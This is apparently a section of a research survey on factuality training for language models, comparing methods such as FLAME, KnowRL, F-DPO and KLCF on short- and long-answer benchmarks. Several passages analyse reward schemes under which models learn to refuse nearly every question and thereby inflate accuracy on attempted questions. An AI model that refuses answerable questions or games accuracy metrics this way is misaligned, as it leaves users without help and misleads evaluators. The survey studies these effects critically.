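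## Whether training on long answers helps with short questions

As with the compulsory profile, a model answering a short question cannot skip a fact it is uncertain about. A biography of the fictional sculptor can leave out her year of birth without losing any precision. If a user asks only for that year, the model can give the right one, give a wrong one, or abstain. Better recall should help with both kinds of request. Caution helps with short questions only if the model answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

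A model may also get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one, or the reverse. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put 3,000 factual questions to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every question alone and also as one of five in a longer request. Nearly all the models did better on the separate questions. For 73 to 78 percent of the facts, a model was either right both times or wrong both times. If the two sets of answers were unrelated and each 40 percent correct, they would agree on 52 percent of the facts. Knowledge therefore does carry over between the two formats, but for about a quarter of the facts, whether a model is right depends on how the question is asked.

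In the longer answers, accuracy dropped from 51 percent for the first fact requested to 30 percent for the fifth. The later facts may have been harder. But if length causes some of the errors, training could remove those errors from long answers without making short answers more accurate.

Practice with a particular form of question also seems to matter. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that training a model on one form of request helps it later retrieve other facts when asked in that form, even if the training answers are wrong. A model trained only on biographies gets no practice with short questions.

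### Two kinds of accuracy

Suppose a model gets C questions right and W wrong, and abstains on A. There are two ways to calculate its accuracy:

$$\text{over all questions}=\frac{C}{C+W+A},\qquad \text{over attempted questions}=\frac{C}{C+W}$$

The table shows how abstaining would change these figures for a model that would otherwise get 30 of 100 questions right.

| Behavior | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, attempted |
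|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Abstains on 40 it would get wrong | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 50% |
| Abstains on 40 at random | 18 | 42 | 40 | 18% | 30% |
| Answers only the five it is surest of | 4 | 1 | 95 | 4% | 80% |

Abstaining raises a model's accuracy on attempted questions when the model skips those it is less likely to get right, but it can never raise accuracy over all questions. The last model in the table has by far the best score on attempted questions, but it would be useless to most people.

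### Short questions after biography training

Yuan and colleagues trained two Llama chatbots on biographies of famous people and also tested them on two sets of short questions. One set has 946 ordinary questions, such as "What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child?" The other has 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he received the 1921 prize). The next table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three rows are averages across all five training methods. For the last two, the training data also included the short preference pairs that had mixed effects on FAVA.

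| Training data | Llama-2: ordinary | False premise | Llama-3: ordinary | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 23.0 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Biography pairs, DPO | 65.1 | 36.2 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Biography pairs, all methods | 64.6 | 37.5 | 67.7 | 63.0 |
| Biography pairs and trivia questions | 71.8 | 23.0 | 80.2 | 54.8 |
| Biography pairs and single-fact preferences | 68.2 | 35.9 | 76.6 | 84.7 |

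Accuracy on ordinary questions fell after biography training in all ten runs. Some of the drops could be due to chance, but Llama-2's accuracy also kept falling as the number of biography pairs grew, which suggests that the training caused the decline.

Losses on individual tests were larger than the paper's summary implies. The summary's maximum drop of 8.47 percent is the fall in Llama-3's average score across four tests, from 78.18 to 69.71, after training with RSO. That average includes new biographies, on which the model improved. In the same run, accuracy on false-premise questions fell by almost 36 points, from 82.9 to 47.3 percent. The largest drop on ordinary questions was 18 points, for Llama-3 after training with IPO.

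The false-premise results went in opposite directions for the two models. Llama-2 improved with every method. KTO helped it most on false-premise questions, by 21 points, but also hurt it most on ordinary questions, by 7 points. Llama-2 may have become more willing to challenge any question, whether or not the premise was false. That can't fully explain the results for Llama-3, which got worse at both tasks after DPO. Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, so we can't tell how many of the lost correct answers became errors and how many became refusals.

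The added data helped most with the task it resembled. Adding trivia questions raised accuracy on ordinary questions above its original level in both models, but lowered accuracy on questions with false premises compared with training on biography pairs alone. Adding single-fact preferences, which ask the model whether a statement is true or false, brought Llama-3's false-premise accuracy back to slightly above its original level. This fits the finding that practice with one form of request also helps when the same form is used to ask about new facts. The results also suggest that including some short questions is an easy way to remedy the harm from biography training.

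Short questions may also call for a different way of choosing training data. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the Wikipedia filter did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA questions, whereas the probe did better on biographies. This may be because the probe tends to select general statements, which don't answer a question that asks for a date.

### How answer format affects the scores

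Amatya and colleagues included short questions in their common benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO train on long answers, while KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions.

| Training | SimpleQA: right | Abstained | Right, of attempted | TruthfulQA: right | Abstained | Right, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 41.6% | 10.8% | 46.6% |
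| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 42.4% | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 11.1% | 48.9% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 23.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 12.4% | 45.9% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

FLAME and FactAlign stayed within two points of the untrained model's overall accuracy on both tests, so they neither helped much nor did the kind of damage that Yuan and colleagues found. On SimpleQA, FLAME answered 32 questions correctly, compared with the untrained model's 34, but made 37 fewer errors because it abstained more often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted therefore rose by more than three points.

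On SimpleQA, FactGRPO attempted about three times as many questions as the untrained model, and got 18 more right and 380 more wrong. On TruthfulQA, it abstained more than the untrained model and was less accurate when it did answer, which lowered its overall score by about 18 points. A general change in caution would not explain why it attempted more questions on one test and fewer on the other.

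The format of the model's answers is a more likely cause. The reasoning format that FactGRPO teaches appeared in most of the model's long answers, but in only 6 percent of its SimpleQA answers and under 1 percent of its TruthfulQA answers. Its SimpleQA answers were also almost five times as long as the untrained model's. Amatya and colleagues capped answers to short questions at 256 tokens, so the model may sometimes have hit the limit before answering.

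The reward for accuracy does not seem to have caused the drop on TruthfulQA. The model already scored only 23.6 percent after SFT alone, and online training then turned 38 wrong answers into right ones and 42 right answers into wrong ones. A second judging model graded more leniently and changed up to a third of the labels, but it also found a drop of about 17 points. The FactGRPO team's full-length training might give different results.

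Training on short questions can also give poor results. FAITH learned from very brief reference answers and did even worse than FactGRPO on TruthfulQA, where many questions need at least a sentence of explanation. Although FAITH rewards refusals, the reproduced model never abstained on SimpleQA and got 951 of 1,000 questions wrong.

### Learning when to abstain

KnowRL, which Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *KnowRL*, makes abstaining more attractive. It gives a correct answer 2 points, a refusal 1 point and a wrong answer −1, with further terms for format and for the accuracy of the reasoning. If a model has a probability p of being right, leaving those further terms aside, an attempt earns on average

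$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

A refusal therefore earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. The models in these experiments get about one SimpleQA question in 50 right, so they would earn more reward by refusing almost every question.

Ren and colleagues report that, after training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers to 57.7 percent of 300 SimpleQA questions, down from 78.0 percent. Refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent, while the number of correct answers stayed at five.

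The model that the KnowRL team released refuses far more often. When Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10.2 to 93.0 percent and correct answers fell from nine to two. Its score still rose from 2.00 to 5.71 percent, because the score counts only attempted questions and the model attempted just 35. With one fewer correct answer, the score would have been 2.86 percent.

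The training is unstable. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97 percent of the training questions. In another run, which used a lower learning rate after an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning, it ended up refusing almost none.

Ren and colleagues also used FactTune as a baseline, apparently training it on the same questions as KnowRL. Its results on SimpleQA were similar to KnowRL's. The distilled DeepSeek model made fewer errors and still got five questions right, while Skywork-OR1-7B went from seven right answers to one. These results are weak evidence about FactTune's usual training on biographies, but they suggest that ranking answers by factuality can teach a model to refuse even without an explicit reward for refusing.

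The experiment with Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward that halved the length of Qwen3-8B's biographies, is a better test of transfer. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the reward to train the model on real user prompts that call for factual content. They then tested the model on short questions from PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They ran each test twice, once telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure and once telling it to make its best guess.

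| Qwen3-8B | PopQA: wrong when free to abstain | Right when guessing | GPQA: wrong when free to abstain | Right when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 20.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| DPO on long answers | 65.2% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 47.5% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 43.6% | 19.6% | 41.1% | 47.7% |
| Online, Binary RAR | 26.8% | 20.6% | 28.3% | 48.8% |

Binary RAR greatly reduced wrong answers on both PopQA and GPQA. Going by the published rates, the model gave about 44 fewer wrong answers per 100 PopQA questions and only two or three fewer right ones. If it had abstained just as often but at random, it would have lost about ten right answers. On GPQA, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and nearly five fewer right ones, which is a worse ratio than on PopQA but still much better than random abstention would give.

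When the model had to guess, its accuracy hardly changed, so training had taught it when to abstain but had not improved its recall. Caution similarly explained most of the gains on new subjects. The online VeriScore reward had a similar but weaker effect. DPO made little difference on GPQA and a modest one on PopQA, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B it did not reduce wrong answers on PopQA.

The training prompts came from real conversations, so they probably included some short questions. The test instructions also invited the model to abstain, and it might abstain less often when users don't invite it to. Even so, this is the best evidence that factuality training can reduce errors on short questions without a dedicated set of them.

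### What TruthfulQA scores can show

TruthfulQA results are hard to compare because researchers score the test in several ways. Amatya and colleagues had a model judge free-form answers. In the multiple-choice version, researchers usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of true and false answers. MC1, a multiple-choice score, measures how often the single correct answer has the highest probability.

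In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used MC1 to test F-DPO, a version of DPO that labels each whole answer as factual or not. On 500 questions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.500 to 0.585, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.472. The gain of about 42 questions is probably too large to be chance, but Chaduvula and colleagues ran this test on only one of their seven models.

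The multiple-choice gain shows that the model became better at telling supplied true statements from false ones, but not that it would write the true statement unprompted or abstain when unsure. This distinction matters for F-DPO because its training data includes accurate answers that a language model rewrote to contain plausible errors. Learning to assign a lower probability to such rewrites is very close to what MC1 measures.

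When the same F-DPO model wrote its own answers, they matched the true reference answers slightly less well than before. The BLEU score fell from 0.106 to 0.099 and the ROUGE score from 0.315 to 0.306. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the drop to more cautious and concise answers, which is plausible, but these scores can't confirm it because they measure overlap in wording. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" shares nearly all its words with "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", and a correct answer worded differently from the reference may share few words with it.

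FLAME's TruthfulQA results are based entirely on such scores. Compared with the ordinary pipeline, FLAME raised BLEU from 0.03 to 0.20 and ROUGE from 0.54 to 0.96. But compared with SFT on human answers, FLAME had a lower BLEU (0.20 against 0.37) and a higher ROUGE (0.96 against 0.20). Lin and colleagues suggest that the SFT models' shorter answers explain this discrepancy. If length can reverse the ranking, the improvement over the ordinary pipeline is weak evidence of greater accuracy. The judged answers in the common benchmark are better evidence, and FLAME's gain on them was under one point.

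The scales also differ. Ren and colleagues report BLEU scores above 50 on TruthfulQA, probably because they count the share of questions where the answer is closer to a true reference than to a false one. FLAME's much smaller scores may be the average difference between an answer's similarity to the true reference and its similarity to the false one. A BLEU score from one of these papers therefore can't serve as a baseline for another.

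### Asking for the same facts both ways

The paired requests that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues built would allow a direct test. Researchers would train a chatbot only on long answers, then ask for each of the 3,000 facts in three ways: as part of a longer request, alone with permission to abstain, and alone with an instruction to guess. They would report how many answers were right, wrong or missing for each way of asking.

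When the model has to guess, only better recall would raise accuracy, as with the compulsory profile. If one answer in five changes between right and wrong after training, 3,000 questions would give a margin of error of about 1.6 points, small enough to detect losses like those Yuan and colleagues reported.

Two additions to the experiment would help explain any loss of accuracy on short questions. First, the researchers would train a second model on the same long answers mixed with a few hundred short questions about unrelated facts. If its accuracy recovered, the loss would come from the form of the answers rather than from missing knowledge. Second, they would pair each false-premise question with a sound version, such as why Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. A model that had only become more likely to reject premises would reject both versions.

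## Whether gains persist in larger and newer models

Apart from FLAME and Baichuan-M3, nearly all the experiments so far trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial chatbots have. Larger models could gain more or less from this training. A larger model stores more facts and may be better at identifying its doubtful claims. But it also makes fewer errors before this training, and it may repeat the remaining errors in every draft, in which case ranking the drafts cannot fix them.

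Researchers could measure the effect of size by training several sizes of one model family with the same recipe, prompts and scorer. All sizes should start from the same stage, since a finished chatbot usually gains less than a model fresh from pre-training. If the models learn from their own answers, the training data will differ at each size, but the method of sampling and ranking the answers can stay the same. Each size also needs a control, such as ordinary preference training on the same prompts. Larger models usually start with fewer errors, so the results should include relative cuts in the error rate as well as percentage-point cuts.

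### F-DPO on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues applied F-DPO to seven finished chatbots with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They took preference pairs from an existing collection and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They added the deliberately corrupted answers described earlier, for a total of 45,000 pairs.

F-DPO changes DPO in two ways. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then requires a much wider gap between the two answers when only the preferred one is factual:

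$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda d)\big)\right],\qquad m=\log\frac{h(y_w)}{h(y_l)}$$

As in the DPO loss, h(y) measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The label d is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual. Otherwise d is 0, and the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. The main experiments use λ = 100. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO gives a pair half its maximum weight at the start of training and only 5 percent once m reaches 30. At m = 30, F-DPO still gives a pair with d = 1 over 99 percent of its maximum weight, so training keeps raising the preferred answer's likelihood relative to the other's.

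All seven models learned from the same preference pairs, which makes them easier to compare. However, the answers in those pairs did not come from the models themselves, so F-DPO is similar to FactTune but not the same method. F-DPO also measures errors differently. Its hallucination rate is the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, not the share of false claims.

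| Model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | Change from DPO | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | −25% | −31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | −18% | +18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | −66% | −55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | −47% | −40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | −72% | −80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | −26% | −6% |
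| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | −90% | −89% |

The relative gain does not shrink with size among these models, and the largest model gained the most. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that larger models have more knowledge for the training to draw out. But the model family seems to matter at least as much. The three Qwen models, each from a different generation, all gained more than any of the others. The two Gemma models are the only ones that differ in size within one generation, and their reductions relative to DPO were similar, at 18 and 26 percent.

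The exact figure for the 14-billion-parameter model is also uncertain. The rates are all multiples of 0.2 percent, which suggests a test of 500 prompts, so the model's 0.8 percent would be four answers. When the researchers left out pairs in which both answers were hallucinated, its rate was 2.4 percent, a reduction of 70 percent instead of 90. The same change gave Qwen3-8B a rate of 9.2 percent, close to its main result.

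A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training answers and graded the test. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but it sometimes graded something other than factuality. When asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the model trained with ordinary DPO complied and scored 1 for factuality because GPT-4o-mini marked it down for illegality. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the drop in "hallucinations" may therefore reflect more refusals of harmful requests.

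The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval's general instructions, which did not come from the training collection. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate from 11.0 to 9.0 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 0.9 to 0.8 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The rate rose from 1.7 to 3.0 percent for Qwen3-8B, which had one of the largest gains on the main test. The larger models had little room to improve on this test, so we can't tell from it whether F-DPO would help them on harder questions.

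### One model family at three sizes

Li and colleagues came closer to properly testing the effect of model size with KLCF, the online method that rewards a model for stating facts it has already learned. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, each from its pre-trained model, and used the same scorers for all three. The table shows precision before and after training, with the relative cut in error rate averaged over the four test sets.

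| Size | Biographies | LongWiki | LongFact | FACTORY (hard) | Average cut in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.6 → 55.0 | 35.9 → 48.7 | 60.0 → 67.5 | 26.7 → 30.1 | 18% |
| 14B | 46.8 → 61.2 | 43.5 → 55.2 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 30.2 → 35.0 | 15% |
| 32B | 40.0 → 59.3 | 45.3 → 53.2 | 69.1 → 74.7 | 31.8 → 43.4 | 20% |

The gains persisted at 32 billion parameters. Recall also rose at every size on the three sets that measure it, so the models did not gain precision by saying less. The differences between sizes are too irregular to show a trend. On biographies, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 14-billion-parameter one before factuality training, so it had more room to improve.

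Li and colleagues rebuilt the checklists and the truthfulness model for each model size, which makes sense because the method depends on what each model knows. The three truthfulness models were about equally accurate (82 to 83 percent).

The main weakness is that the gains in the table are measured from a pre-trained model rather than a finished chatbot. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the finished chatbot, had a precision of 61.1 percent on biographies and 54.8 percent on LongWiki without any KLCF training. The pre-trained model reached almost the same precision after KLCF (61.2 and 55.2 percent), though with higher recall. Ordinary chatbot training may therefore have provided much of the same gain in precision. When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to the finished chatbot, its biography precision rose by only 3.9 points, compared with 14.4 for the pre-trained model. They tested this, and a rival reward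 based on FActScore, only at 14 billion parameters. The whole procedure works about as well at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but we don't know how much its factuality reward contributes at either size.

Results on short questions are also unclear. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested a method that uses a collection of texts to reward a model's reasoning about factual questions. The average gain in accuracy rose across three increasing sizes of Qwen3, from 4.6 to 5.3 to 11.3 points. For Llama, it fell from 7.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.8 at 8 billion. Yang and colleagues report that their gains in recall held across model sizes.

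### Why the 70-billion-parameter results do not settle it

In FLAME, Lin and colleagues tested models with 7 and 70 billion parameters in two different experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect of model size. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on biographies of 500 people and compared it with a model that had learned to imitate its own biographies. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model on general instructions and compared it with one trained with the ordinary pipeline.

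Whether the gain on biographies grows or shrinks with model size depends on the baseline. Measured against ordinary DPO, it was 3.7 points for the small model and 5.6 for the large one. But the closest counterpart to the small experiment is the large model trained on factuality pairs alone, which gained 2.4 points over its SFT starting point. Size had a much larger effect, since before any fine-tuning the small model scored 39.1 percent and the large one 53.1 percent. The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues does not show how the gain changes with size, because they rebuilt FLAME at 70 billion parameters but ran their common benchmark only at 8 billion.

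Gu and colleagues used Mask-DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then had a higher share of correct sentences on ANAH questions than the 70-billion-parameter version without this training (77.5 percent compared with 53.4). This compares the effect of training with the effect of size. It does not show how much the larger model would improve with the same training, because the study did not train it.

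How training compares with model size depends on the scorer. The small trained model led the larger one by 24 points when scored with ANAH-v2, which had also ranked the training answers, but by less than four points on the same questions when scored with FActScore.

### What frontier developers report

OpenAI has published error rates for long answers from much more capable models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the most detailed results, though the company has since released several newer models. OpenAI had its earlier reasoning model o3 list the relevant claims in each answer and check them on the web. The next table combines two charts from the system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. It shows the share of claims that were wrong without web search and, where OpenAI tested both, with it.

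| Model | LongFact: concepts | LongFact: objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| GPT-5, small reasoning version | 0.9% / 0.6% | 1.8% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 had less than a fifth of o3's error rate on every set. But GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, did about as well on LongFact. Much of the improvement over o3 therefore reversed an increase in errors that came with an earlier reasoning model. The fast version of GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o overall and slightly worse on biographies.

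OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to search the web effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge. It does not describe a version of GPT-5 without the training to hallucinate less, so the comparison with o3 cannot separate the effect of that training from the effects of other differences between the models. The table isolates only the effect of web search, which cut o3's error rate on biographies by three-quarters.

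Some of the improvement on short questions comes from leaving more of them unanswered. On SimpleQA without web access, the small reasoning version of GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 26 percent of questions, compared with 75 percent for its predecessor, o4-mini. Its share of right answers was also slightly lower, at 22 percent compared with 24. The new model must therefore have left about half of the questions unanswered, while o4-mini answered almost all of them.

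OpenAI also measured accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. Another chart from the system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, includes the number of correct claims. The last column is a rough estimate based on the other two.

| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
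| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

The reasoning version removed 0.8 wrong claims per answer and lost about half a correct one. The fast version lost about two correct claims for each wrong one it removed. That is still better than deleting claims at random, but part of the fast version's lower error rate came from including fewer claims.

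When error rates are this low, the checker's mistakes also matter more. If a checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims, a model that halves its real error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent will appear to improve only from about 2.0 to 1.5 percent. Low error rates on LongFact also don't guarantee accuracy on harder details. According to a *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress, GPT-5 without internet access got 39 percent of citations wrong in one researcher's test.

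Later results have similar limits. The commentator karozieminski says OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, show that individual claims were right about 23 percent more often than GPT-5.4's, while answers were only 3 percent less likely to contain any mistake. The first figure is probably a fall in the error rate, since accuracy that already exceeds 81 percent cannot rise by 23 percent. Longer answers would explain the difference. Suppose the error rate per claim falls from 5 to 3.85 percent and errors are independent. If answers grow from 10 claims to between 12 and 13, the share with at least one error falls only from 40 to 39 percent.

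Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that had been flagged for factual errors. If the flagged errors came from the older model, the second comparison favored the newer one, because it used conversations where the older model was already known to have failed.

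None of these OpenAI comparisons separates the effect of factuality rewards from the effects of model size, reasoning and web search. The Baichuan-M3 experiment comes closer because it varied only the factuality penalty. Its result suggests that factuality rewards can still help a 235-billion-parameter model, at least in medical consultations.
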